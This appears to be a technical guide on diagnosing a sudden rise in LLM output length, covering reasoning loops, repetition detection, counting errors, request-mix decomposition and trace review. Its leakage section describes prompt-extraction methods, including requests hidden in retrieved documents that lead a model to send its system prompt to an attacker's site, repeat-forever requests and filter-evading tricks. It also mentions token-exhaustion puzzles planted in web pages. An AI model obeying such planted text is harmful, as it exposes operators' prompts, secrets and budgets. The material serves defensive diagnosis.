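*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a limit on the number of steps, such as 25, and a check for repeated pairs of actions and results. It also suggests comparing the meaning of consecutive actions, to catch an agent that searches for "refund policy" and then "policy on refunds". The tianpan.co blog post *The AI Incident Response Playbook* proposes stopping an agent that calls the same tool with the same arguments more than twice. That rule would stop an agent that is waiting for a long job to finish, which may have to check the job's status dozens of times. If each check returns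 "still running", the agent would also trigger the check for repeated pairs.

The same post describes two agents that spent 11 days asking each other for clarification while weekly costs rose from $127 to $47,000. It gives no source for the story, so the story is weak evidence of how expensive these loops get.

### A simple repetition detector

An operator that has stored the text of its responses can search for exact repetition with a short program based on Pipis and colleagues' definition:

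1. Divide the response into tokens, including the reasoning if the provider returns it.
2. Take tokens 1 to 30, then 2 to 31, then 3 to 32, and so on to the end.
3. Count how often each sequence of 30 tokens occurs.
4. If any sequence occurs at least 20 times, flag the response.
5. Check whether the flagged response hit the output cap and was still repeating at the end.

The program should run on responses from before the jump as well, because some repetition may be normal for the service.

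How many responses are flagged as looping depends heavily on the detection thresholds. When Pipis and colleagues loosened their rule to flag any response in which a sequence of 10 tokens occurred at least 10 times, the share of QwQ-32B's responses flagged rose from 4% to 49%. They inspected responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false positives, such as solutions that reused a long mathematical expression.

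Even the stricter rule can flag legitimate text. A table with many empty cells, a list of identical legal clauses or a file full of zeros may contain the same 30 tokens dozens of times. Ordinary tables are less of a problem because a different name or number in each row usually breaks the sequence. Step 5 removes most false positives, because a legitimate table normally ends. But it also removes loops that the model eventually escaped, which can still add thousands of tokens, and it leaves in legitimate tables that the cap cut off.

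Loops with a long repeating unit can escape detection. If a model repeats a passage of L tokens, a 30-token sequence from it takes 30 + 19 × L tokens to occur 20 times. A repeated 12-token sentence therefore triggers the detector after 258 tokens, and a 200-token passage after 3,830. A 500-token passage would need 9,530 tokens, more than the hypothetical service's cap of 8,000. An operator with a low cap should also run the detector with a lower count, such as five, and read what it flags.

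A detector that looks for identical tokens misses a loop when the model rephrases it each time. In one of Pipis and colleagues' examples, OpenThinker3 kept explaining that a two-letter word consists of its letters in alphabetical order, at first in different words each time. Using a second model to compare the meaning of sentences can catch such loops, but it can also flag careful reasoning, which returns to the same point several times too. A person therefore has to read a sample to decide whether the model was making progress.

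None of this works when the provider hides the reasoning. The operator then sees only the number of reasoning tokens, the stop reason and any visible output. A response with 8,000 reasoning tokens, no answer and the stop reason `max_tokens` may be a loop, but a hard problem that needed 9,000 tokens would look the same.

### The pattern loops predict

If reasoning loops caused the jump, most of the extra tokens should be reasoning tokens in a small share of responses. The share of responses that hit the token cap should rise sharply while the median length hardly changes, and the capped responses should contain repeated text. Visible output may shrink, since a model that uses up the cap on reasoning never gets to its answer. The capped responses should come mostly from hard questions, unless the model behaves like Phi-4 and gets stuck in a loop after solving easy ones.

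Raising the cap on output length doesn't fix a reasoning loop, but it can help identify one. A model stuck in exact repetition will usually continue until it reaches the cap, so if the operator doubles the cap from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, the response grows to 16,000 tokens. Long reasoning that is making progress will often finish before it reaches the new cap.

If loops suddenly increase, something must have caused the increase. The operator may have lowered the temperature to make answers more consistent, or switched to a smaller model to save money. Suppose 5% of the hypothetical service's requests are hard problems, and a new setting makes the model loop on 30% of them, as the smallest OpenThinker3 model did on AIME at temperature zero. Loops would then appear in 1.5% of all responses, nearly enough to explain the jump. The loops would have produced the extra tokens, but the operator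 would have to change the setting back to get rid of them.

Some token-exhaustion attacks also cause loops by deliberately pushing a model into repetition, and an operator can't identify them from the repeated text alone. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* gives successful attacks the same loop label as other looping responses. A request for a square root to 700 decimal places could come from a student, a tester or someone trying to run up the bill. To tell them apart, the operator has to check whether the looping responses share an account or a retrieved document, as with any other suspected attack.

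## Leakage of the system prompt as the cause

A response can also get longer because the model repeats the operator's system prompt. The hypothetical service has a system prompt of 1,500 tokens. If the model copies the whole prompt and then answers the user as usual, an average response grows from 300 tokens to 1,800.

### How the prompt gets into a response

A user can ask for the system prompt directly. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) also describes implicit requests, such as a half-finished template that the model completes with its own instructions.

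An attacker can hide a request for the system prompt in a document that the service retrieves. The model may then copy the prompt into a tool call, such as a web request to the attacker's site, and give the user a normal answer. The copy still counts as output because the model generated it.

A template error can leak the system prompt without any attacker. The serving software uses a template to join the system prompt, the user's message and any earlier replies into one text, with special markers between the parts. If a developer breaks this template, the model may treat the system prompt as part of the conversation and repeat it. Or the model may answer normally, but the program sends the prompt to the user along with the answer. In that case, the provider's `output_tokens` figure stays the same, and only the length of the delivered text increases.

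A model may also quote its instructions when explaining an answer. If a user asks why the service won't give a discount, the answer may include the operator's rule on discounts. This usually adds only a sentence or two, and the operator may be happy with it.

Some leaks don't involve the model, so they add no output tokens. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in an interface for language models. When an ordinary user logged in, the application made a web request, and the reply contained the system prompts that administrators had set.

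Leaked reasoning can look similar to a leaked system prompt. If a program shows the user reasoning that it normally hides, the visible output gets longer, but the logged token count doesn't rise because it already included the reasoning. Most of the leaked text will be about the user's question, although it may also quote the system prompt.

A model can also recite text from its training data, such as a famous pamphlet. Comparing the response with the system prompt normally rules out leakage, because the pamphlet isn't in the prompt. The comparison is less conclusive if the operator has published the prompt, because the model could have learned it in training.

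### How much length a copy adds

Leakage could explain the whole jump in the hypothetical service. Suppose the service runs on twelve servers, and an overnight deployment breaks the template on one of them, so that every reply from that server starts with the system prompt. About 8% of responses, or 4,000 a day, would then contain a full copy of the 1,500-token prompt, which adds 4,000 × 1,500 = 6 million tokens a day. This could happen without an attacker, a new model or a change in what users ask for.

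The affected responses would be easy to see in a plot of lengths, because each would be at least 1,500 tokens long. With the two lognormal distributions assumed earlier, one for short answers and one for reports, the median would rise only from 210 to about 220 tokens, the 95th percentile would double from 850 to about 1,700, and almost no responses would reach the cap.

The prompt's length limits what leakage can explain, since one full copy adds about as many tokens as the prompt contains. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 150 system prompts for *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of 4,000 or more. Claude Code disclosed 6,973 tokens when Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked it for its system prompt in *Just Ask*. The table shows how many full copies a day would add 6 million tokens.

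| System prompt | Tokens | Full copies needed per day | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple persona, in Li and colleagues | 100 | 60,000 | 120% |
| Agent with tools, in Li and colleagues | 500 | 12,000 | 24% |
| Hypothetical service | 1,500 | 4,000 | 8% |
| Commercial product, in Li and colleagues | 4,000 | 1,500 | 3% |
| Claude Code, in Zheng and colleagues | 6,973 | 860 | 1.7% |

A 100-token prompt couldn't explain the jump even if every response repeated it. More responses would also have to leak the prompt if the copy replaced the normal answer. In the hypothetical service, each leak would then add only 1,200 tokens, so 5,000 responses, or 10% of the traffic, would have to contain one.

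Some leaks add more tokens than one copy of the system prompt. One kind of implicit request asks the model to repeat its prompt forever, which could fill the output up to the cap. The leak then becomes token exhaustion, and about 780 such responses would be enough to cause the jump. An attacker may also ask for a symbol between every two words to get past a filter, which can roughly double the length of the copy.

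A small leak can be serious without noticeably changing the mean. If one person extracts the 1,500-token prompt once, the day's mean rises by 0.03 tokens. A template error that put a full copy in every reply would raise the mean from 300 to 1,800, far above the 420 in the logs. If every reply instead contained the same 120-token passage from the prompt, the mean would rise to exactly 420. Short answers would become 60% longer and reports only 17% longer, whereas a new tokenizer would lengthen both by a similar proportion.

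### Measuring overlap with the prompt

The simplest test for leakage is to search each response for exact passages from the system prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used a strict version in which every sentence of the prompt had to appear word for word. That test fails if the model changes a capital letter or a space, so they also used the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is

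(tokens in the longest common subsequence) / (tokens in the prompt),

and they counted 90% or more as a leak.

A system prompt might contain these ten words: "Offer refunds within 30 days. Never promise a delivery date." For simplicity, we count each word as one token and ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Response | Longest common subsequence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "My instructions are to offer refunds within 30 days and never promise a date." | offer refunds within 30 days never promise a date | 9/10 = 90% |
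| "We offer refunds within 30 days, but I can't promise a delivery date." | offer refunds within 30 days promise a delivery date | 9/10 = 90% |
| "I must give people a month to return things and guarantee no arrival times." | a | 1/10 = 10% |

The response in the top row is a leak. The one below it is a good answer to a customer, but it gets the same score because it restates the policy. It also shares a run of five words with the prompt, so a search for five-word overlaps would flag it too. The response in the bottom row reveals both instructions in different words and scores only 10%.

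With a long prompt, the 90% threshold produces fewer false positives. Even a 200-token answer about refunds that closely follows the policy can contain at most about 13% of a 1,500-token prompt. But a response that leaks half of the prompt scores only about 50%, so it goes undetected. Lowering the threshold would catch more partial leaks but also flag more ordinary policy answers.

Long responses also tend to score higher by chance, because common words such as "the" and "to" are more likely to appear in the right order somewhere in them. The average score can therefore rise after a jump in length even if nothing has leaked. Scoring the responses against an unrelated prompt of the same length would show how much of the rise is due to chance.

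An operator can avoid most of these false positives by planting marker strings in the system prompt. A marker is a random series of letters and digits that has no other reason to appear in a response, so even one occurrence is strong evidence of a leak. Placing different markers at the beginning, middle and end helps catch partial copies, and changing them with each version of the prompt shows which version leaked. A paraphrase will usually leave the markers out, though, and a partial copy may include only text between them.

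To detect a paraphrased or translated leak, the operator has to compare meaning. The operator can convert the system prompt and the response into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure how similar they are. A language model can also judge how much of the prompt the response reveals. If the leak is translated, the operator can first translate the response back. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito obtained Bing Chat's system prompt in Japanese, although the same request in English failed, probably because a filter blocked exact copies.

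Comparing meaning makes the problem with policy answers worse, because a correct statement of the refund policy means much the same as the instruction behind it. Similarity scores can also be very poor measures of meaning. Li and colleagues compared an instruction to summarise events from a user's calendar with a paraphrase and with a reversed version that told the agent to refuse the task. The reversed version scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence, while the paraphrase scored 27. BERTScore, which uses embeddings of individual tokens, also gave the reversed version the higher score, by 97 to 87.

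To diagnose a jump, the operator also needs to know how many tokens of each response came from the system prompt. A one-paragraph summary of a 1,500-token prompt may reveal everything important in it and add only 100 tokens.

### How easily models reveal their prompts

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito ran the first of these studies in which the true prompts were known. They tested 11 models on 853 prompts, including role descriptions, first messages from shared ChatGPT conversations and instructions written by a language model. They sent up to 105 requests per prompt, and a small model chose the response that best agreed with the others. By the 90% measure, the average success rate ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for the largest Llama 2 chat model. It was 86% for GPT-4, which received only 15 requests per prompt. These models are now old, and most of the prompts were much shorter than those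 of current products.

Deployed applications are also vulnerable to prompt extraction. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who found this vulnerability in 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose).

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and Coze. They sent each request ten times. Where possible, they asked the developer to confirm that the output was the system prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten responses had consistent content and two researchers independently agreed. By these criteria, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their system prompts, with rates from 81.0%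 to 93.5% across platforms.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. Such instructions therefore often fail, but we can't tell how much they help, because Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had them too. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions more directly, on four models with known prompts. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by 6.0%, and a prompt that described the types of attack reduced it by 18.4%.

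Yang and colleagues suggest that these instructions fail because the model gives them too little attention. They measured attention in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When an attack succeeded, the model tended to give less weight to the protective instruction and more to the attacker's request, starting with the first generated token. The raw attention scores differed only slightly, but the softmax function, which converts the scores into weights, amplifies small differences exponentially. The explanation is plausible, but this correlation doesn't prove that the shift in attention causes attacks to succeed.

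Zheng and colleagues reported the highest success rate for extracting prompts, but it is also the hardest to interpret because they had no true prompt to compare with for most of the models. They had a coding agent try to extract the prompts of 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts each, and reported success on all of them. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different methods gave similar text. For one part of Claude Code, they could compare the extracted prompt with one recovered from the published software, and the two had a similarity of 0.94.

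A model can invent its answers even when they are consistent. Zheng and colleagues accessed the models through an API, where the caller normally supplies the system prompt, so some models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. In 26.8% of cases, the model named the wrong company as its developer, an error that a genuine prompt from the real developer would be unlikely to contain. An invented prompt also lengthens a response, but it is a hallucination and should have little exact overlap with the real prompt.

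Long prompts and restricted output make extraction harder. When Li and colleagues tried an older attack on their 150 prompts, it was less accurate on longer, more complex prompts and when a program removed the reasoning and tool calls and returned only the final answer. Their own method did better than earlier ones on GPT-4o and six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. They also describe attacks that reconstruct a prompt from a model's ordinary answers. Because the model doesn't copy its instructions in these attacks, output length may not change.

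These success rates don't measure how often prompts leak in normal traffic. An attacker needs only one good copy, and even an attack of 105 requests that each returned the full 1,500 tokens would raise the hypothetical service's mean by only about 3 tokens. 38 such attacks in one day would be needed to explain the jump. A template error is therefore a more likely explanation than a few curious users, although there appears to be no published estimate of how often such errors occur.

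### Secrets in the system prompt

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. OWASP says the prompt should contain no passwords, API keys or database connection details, and that software outside the model should enforce permissions. It argues that disclosure itself isn't the main risk, partly because attackers can work out many of the rules just by using the application. Researchers who study extraction, by contrast, usually treat the prompt as valuable intellectual property.

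This is sound advice, but some operators don't follow it. Yang and colleagues found access secrets in about 17 (1.6%) of the leaking applications. One popular travel planner's system prompt contained the key for a mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. The operator has to replace a leaked key whether the leak added 6 million tokens or 1,500.

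The 2026 edition of OWASP's list has a broader entry, "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else the model receives but the user can't see. A leak that includes this text can add more length than a leak of the system prompt alone. If the hypothetical service gave the model 4,500 tokens of retrieved documents along with the system prompt, a full copy of both would add 6,000 tokens, and 1,000 such responses a day would be enough to explain the jump.

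## Finding where the extra tokens are

Different causes of a jump add tokens in different places. A new tokenizer makes every response longer, while a reasoning loop, a planted document or a broken template on one server lengthens only some of them. The extra tokens may be in the reasoning or in the visible answer. An operator can find out most of this from the logged fields without reading any responses.

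### Checking the count and the date

The jump may be a counting error. OpenAI's `output_tokens` already includes reasoning tokens, according to an answer in the forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, so a program that adds them to it counts them twice. For a response with 3,000 reasoning tokens and 300 visible ones, the program logs 6,300 tokens instead of 3,300.

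OpenAI also calls the same count `completion_tokens` in its Chat Completions interface and `output_tokens` in Responses. If a developer moves some requests to Responses and forgets to change the name, the program may log zeros for them, and the recorded mean then jumps when someone fixes the mistake.

Some interfaces leave reasoning out of the count. *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports a response with 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The missing 142 are presumably reasoning. An operator that logs the completion field gets a length of 18, and one that subtracts the prompt from the total gets 160. In *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, a user of Groq, a company that runs open models for others, reported that the output total was present but the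 reasoning field was always zero, even when the response contained reasoning. All the growth would then seem to be in the visible answer. These are single users' reports, and the companies may have fixed the problems since, but a few test calls will show whether an operator's own counts add up.

Response time is a useful check on the logged token count because it is measured separately. In the year of traffic that Nixon and colleagues analysed, the median time to complete a response rose in proportion to output length and hardly depended on input length. If the logged length is up 40% and responses take no longer than before, the count may be wrong, although a faster model or server could also hide a real increase.

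The operator should also compare the same hours on the same weekday. *ServeGen* found that average output length could differ by a factor of up to 1.46 between periods of the same day. The hypothetical service's jump from 300 to 420 tokens is a factor of 1.4, so comparing midnight with the afternoon could show a jump that large on an ordinary day.

The shape of the jump affects how precisely the operator can date it. Suppose the hypothetical service handles 400 responses an hour at night. With the length distributions assumed earlier, the hourly mean varies by chance by up to about 25 tokens either way, so if every response gets 40% longer, the rise of 120 tokens is obvious within an hour. If a few responses run to the cap instead, the hourly mean varies by almost 100 tokens either way and may take several hours to settle. The operator can then date the jump much more precisely from the first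 few capped responses than from the mean.

The operator can then check its change log for that hour. The log should cover its own deployments, new documents, large customers and the provider's announcements. Several changes can overlap, as they did before Anthropic's post-mortem of April 2026, so the operator still needs to test whether a change with a matching date caused the jump.

### Dividing the rise

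The hypothetical service generates 6 million more tokens a day than before. To find them, the operator takes the responses from a day before the jump and a day after it, sorts them into groups, and subtracts each group's old token total from its new one. The differences add up to 6 million however the operator sorts the responses, so it can try different groupings.

| Division | What a concentrated rise suggests |
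|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible tokens | In reasoning: higher effort, a decoy problem or a loop. In visible output: a wordier model, padding or a leaked prompt |
| Stop reason | At the output cap: a loop, a token-exhaustion attack or a broken stop condition |
| Model version | The new version, its tokenizer or its default settings |
| Request type | An edited prompt for that type, or harder questions |
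| Account | A customer with new requests, or an attacker |
| Language | A tokenizer that uses more tokens for that language, or a faulty translated prompt |
| Retrieved source | Planted text, a document that users want reproduced, or a failed search if there is no source |
| Number of model calls | An agent that repeats tool calls, or a program that retries |

On a reasoning model, a good first step is to count reasoning tokens and visible tokens separately. *ServeGen* found that reasoning was on average up to four times as long as the answer in DeepSeek-R1's traffic, and that it contributed more than the answer to changes in output length. *State of AI* (2026), a study of requests sent through OpenRouter, reports that the average output nearly tripled from about 150 to 400 tokens in under two years, mostly because of reasoning tokens, which a count of visible text would have missed.

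Splitting the extra tokens by account is often quick, because a few customers may send most of the requests. For one model in *ServeGen*, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Traffic to DeepSeek-R1 was less concentrated, but the top 10 of 25,913 clients sent half of the requests.

Heavy users can also hide what is happening to everyone else. Nixon and colleagues found that output length fell over the year when they counted every request equally, but when they took each user's median and grouped users by when they joined, newer users showed no comparable fall. An operator should therefore calculate the average per account as well as per request. If the mean per request has jumped but the typical account's mean hasn't, the increase comes from a few large accounts.

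For agents, the operator should add up the tokens from all the calls in a task. *BRQGen* (2026) does this for a tool that asks follow-up questions about bug reports. When the tool continued past the first round, it made 1.60 to 1.87 calls per report, compared with 1.00 to 1.03 otherwise, and used 2.4 to 3.3 times as many input tokens. *BRQGen* also cautions against comparing token counts across models, because their tokenizers differ.

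A group's share of the rise means little without its share of the tokens before the jump. If every response in the hypothetical service gets 40% longer, the rise isn't concentrated in any one group. Reports still account for 47% of it, though they make up only 20% of the responses, because they were already longer and accounted for 47% of the tokens before the jump.

With enough groups, some will stand out by chance. If an operator with 2,000 accounts flags each one whose output length changes by more than it does on 99% of days, it will flag about 20 accounts on a day when nothing has happened. One cause can also show up in several groupings at once. If a German-speaking customer that mostly requests reports moves to a new model version, the growth will appear under account, language, request type and version. To tell which of these is responsible, the operator can check other German-speaking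 customers on the old version and customers who use other languages on the new one.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how much a division like this can reveal, though it concerns the wording of responses rather than their length. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at first. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company looked at which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins.

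"Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

The division showed where to look but didn't explain why the word was spreading. OpenAI next compared outputs from the model's training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher. Because the tasks were the same, a difference in what users asked for could not explain the result.

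The habit had also spread beyond the setting where it began. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so anyone who compared only growth rates would have missed the connection to that prompt. An operator investigating a jump in length should likewise look at both the percentage growth in each group and the number of tokens that group contributes.

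OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Removing the group with the most goblins didn't remove the habit. A habit of writing long answers could presumably spread in the same way.

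### Separating a changed mix from changed length

If reports rose from 20% to 44% of requests, the hypothetical service's average output length would increase by the full amount of the jump with no change in the model. The operator therefore has to separate changes in the mix of requests from changes in output length for each type of request.

Demographers have the same problem. A country's stillbirth rate can change because mothers are older or because the rate has changed at each age, and *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* separates the two with a formula that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write it out. Applied to output length, it has two parts, each of which the operator calculates for every group and adds up:

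changed mix = (new share − old share) × (old length + new length) / 2

changed length = (new length − old length) × (old share + new share) / 2

Here, "share" is the group's share of requests and "length" is its mean output length. The two sums always add up to the change in the overall mean. Kitagawa devised the formula for rates, but *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* points out that it works whenever a total is the product of two quantities, one of which is generally a composition. The formula therefore applies to mean length, which is the sum of each group's share times its length, and to the cap-saturation rate, but not to a median.

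For the jump caused by more reports, the changed mix adds 0.24 × 700 − 0.24 × 200 = 120 tokens and the changed length adds none. The table compares this with two other ways of getting from 300 to 420 tokens.

| What happened | Reports' share | Short answers | Reports | Tokens from changed mix | Tokens from changed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask for more reports | 20% to 44% | 200 | 700 | 120 | 0 |
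| Every response gets 40% longer | 20% | 200 to 280 | 700 to 980 | 0 | 120 |
| Some of both | 20% to 32% | 200 to 233 | 700 to 817 | 65 | 55 |

In the mixed case, the exact split depends on the lengths assigned to the extra reports. They add 60 tokens to the mean with the old lengths, 70 with the new ones and 65 with Kitagawa's averages. She also devised a three-part version, which here gives 60 tokens for mix, 50 for length and 10 for the two acting together. The choice makes little difference in this example, but it matters more when both changes are large.

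An operator needs only each group's share and mean for this calculation, so it works even if nobody stored the text. Choosing the groups is the hard part. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, classified 100,000 requests to a commercial platform into ten kinds, such as law, science and role-playing. Output lengths were largely similar across all ten, mostly under 300 tokens. On that platform, a shift from legal to scientific questions would have changed the mean very little, so dividing requests by subject would not have helped.

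Prompt length made more difference on the same platform, but its effect varied between groups of models. For models with under 10 billion parameters, the median output was longest for prompts of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens and over 60% shorter for very long prompts. For models with over 100 billion parameters that use only some of them for each token, the median output grew with the prompt and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the models' design, but the two groups also differ greatly in size and probably in what people use them for.

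The groups must depend on the request, not the response. Suppose an operator has no record of what users asked for and classifies every response over 400 tokens as a report. If every response then gets 40% longer, many short answers will pass 400 tokens, and the apparent share of reports will rise from 22% to 33%. The formula will then attribute part of the jump to a change in requests, even though users are asking for the same things as before. Stop reason and number of calls also depend on the response, so they are useful for finding the extra tokens but unsuitable for this formula.

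Groups that are too broad cause the opposite error. The 700-token average for reports in the hypothetical service might come from equal numbers of 500-token summaries and 900-token full analyses. If users start requesting only full analyses, the average report grows by 200 tokens. The formula then attributes 0.2 × 200 = 40 tokens to changed length, although neither kind of report has become longer.

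Comparing single days is also risky when some groups are small. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* used the formula to compare deaths at a hospital in Kazakhstan in 2015 and 2025. The changing mix of birthweights seemed to raise mortality by 0.45 per 1,000, but when the researchers pooled several years at each end of the period, it seemed to lower mortality by 0.91 per 1,000. An operator can similarly pool the data from a week before the jump and compare it with a week after, provided nothing else changed in that time.

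The formula also doesn't show why a part changed, because it is only arithmetic. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* makes the same point about its own use of the formula. For example, requests for reports may have grown because of a new button in the app, a new customer or someone trying to run up the bill.

### Choosing which responses to read

At some point, someone has to read responses, and which ones they read largely determines what they find. Suppose 780 of the day's 50,000 responses ran to the cap and caused the whole jump. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

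(1 − 780 / 50,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 21%.

A sample of 100 responses contains one or two capped responses on average. A reviewer who finds 98 normal responses and two very long ones could easily dismiss the long ones as oddities. The sample needs 191 responses to have a 95% chance of including at least one capped response.

The 1,000 longest responses of the day include all 780 that hit the cap. Together they contain over 6 million tokens, but there is no need to read them all. A random sample of 50 will include about 39 that hit the cap, which should be enough to see whether those responses are loops, puzzles or endless lists.

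But reading only the longest responses is misleading if all responses have grown. With a uniform rise of 40%, only about six of the 1,000 longest would be short answers, even though short answers account for 64 of the 120 tokens added to the mean. A reviewer would read almost nothing but reports and might blame something specific to reports. A random sample avoids this problem and also shows whether the mix of requests has changed. If users have started asking for more reports, a random sample of 100 responses from after the jump will contain about 44 reports instead of 20. The operator therefore needs both the longest responses and a random sample.

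It can add a third by picking tokens at random and reading the response each one belongs to, which makes long responses more likely to be selected without excluding short ones. In the case with 780 capped responses, they contain 30% of the day's tokens, so a sample of 100 would include about 30 of them. With uniform growth, the same method would give about 53 short answers and 47 reports. The sample can't be used directly to estimate how common a fault is, because it overrepresents long responses by design.

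The operator should also compare each response it samples from after the jump with an earlier response to a similar request, matched by account, request type, language and approximate prompt length. Any difference in the text is then less likely to come from a difference in what users wanted.

Matching can make responses appear to have grown when they haven't, if the operator starts from the longest ones. Even on a normal day, the hypothetical service's 1,000 longest responses average about 1,320 tokens, while ordinary reports average 700. If the operator matches today's longest responses with ordinary reports from last week, today's will seem nearly twice as long even if nothing has changed. The operator should compare today's longest 1,000 with the longest 1,000 from a day before the jump, and should start from the random sample when making matched pairs.

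Reviewers shouldn't know which period a response comes from. Someone who has heard that the new model is wordy may notice padding in its answers and overlook the same padding in the old ones. The operator can shuffle the responses and remove dates, model names and token counts, but a reviewer may still guess the period from the length. To prevent this, the operator can show passages of equal length, such as 200 tokens from a random point in each response, and ask whether the passage repeats itself or contains anything the user didn't ask for. A short passage can miss a loop that repeats a long block of text, so the reviewer should see the full response after answering.

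## Examining requests by trace, string search, filter check and replay

The text of a long response often fits several causes. Eight thousand tokens of repeated sums could come from a lower temperature, a hard question or a puzzle that someone planted in a web page. To tell these apart, the operator has to look at everything the model received before responding, then test which change removes the extra length.

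### Following one request

A trace is the stored record of one request, including its inputs, retrieved documents, model calls, tool calls, outputs and token counts. The operator can compare the trace of a long response with the trace of a normal-length response to a similar request, reading both from the start until they differ in a way that could affect length.

Suppose the hypothetical service answers questions for an online shop, and two customers ask nearly the same thing.

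| Step | Normal response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Can I return opened headphones? | Can I return an opened kettle? |
| System prompt | Version 14 | Version 14 |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy | Returns policy, kettle's product page |
| Reasoning tokens | 150 | 6,900 |
| Visible tokens | 90 | 95 |

The extra tokens are in the reasoning, but the traces already differ before that, in the retrieved documents, so the operator should read the kettle's page before looking for a fault in the model. In this example, a supplier has added a logic puzzle to the page, with a note that the return period depends on the solution.

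*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar method for failed runs. The reviewer starts with the twenty most recent failures, follows each from the initial request to the end, and records the first upstream failure that materially changed the run's course. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) attributes repeated mistakes to the step where the flawed strategy first appeared. If an agent runs the same search forty times, the explanation is more likely to be near the first search than the fortieth.

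The first visible difference can still come after the real origin. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) focuses on this problem, using 216 purpose-built faulty traces in which one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record and a later component uses it to update that record. The steps in between look normal. With the full trace, five language models correctly named the step of origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, the models still detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. This is another reason for an operator to store more than the standard fields.

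Some models also name a cause when the evidence doesn't support one. Zhu and Pu made pairs of traces that looked identical but had different origins, and told five models to name an origin only if the evidence pointed to one. Two of the models named an origin every time.

Failures are easier to locate when the trace includes the inputs to each step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures from three agent systems. An agent diagnosing them found the decisive step 30% of the time when given complete traces, compared with 17% when given only outputs. Even the human experts who labelled the failures agreed only moderately on the step at first. To preserve the inputs, tianpan.co advises operators to log the full prompt the model received, instead of just the template, along with each retrieved passage, its source and the date it entered the document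 store.

Reading only the long responses can make an ordinary feature look like the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from ActBench, a set of agent-safety tests. Replies from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the benchmark's designers had put the attack in such replies in 84.6% of the tasks the researchers could classify. The high share therefore doesn't show that these replies are especially dangerous. The operator should likewise check how many normal responses used the kettle's page.

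### When the provider hides the reasoning

The operator may not be able to read the part of the trace that contains most of the extra tokens. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed providers' documentation in May 2026, reports that Anthropic's models can return the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, and that the default depends on the model. OpenAI returns a summary and the number of reasoning tokens.

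A summary of a model's reasoning leaves out most of the text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude models' hidden reasoning on programming problems was about five times as long as the summary. In another test, one summary covered only the last part of the reasoning, which was about formatting the answer and contained no mathematics.

Repetition is the most important detail a summary of the trace can lose when an operator is investigating an unexplained jump in length. The summary "I verified the calculation several times" could describe a model that checked one sum 200 times or one that made 200 different checks. The summary's topic can still be informative. If a customer asks about a kettle and the summary describes a logic puzzle, the operator should look for the puzzle in the documents.

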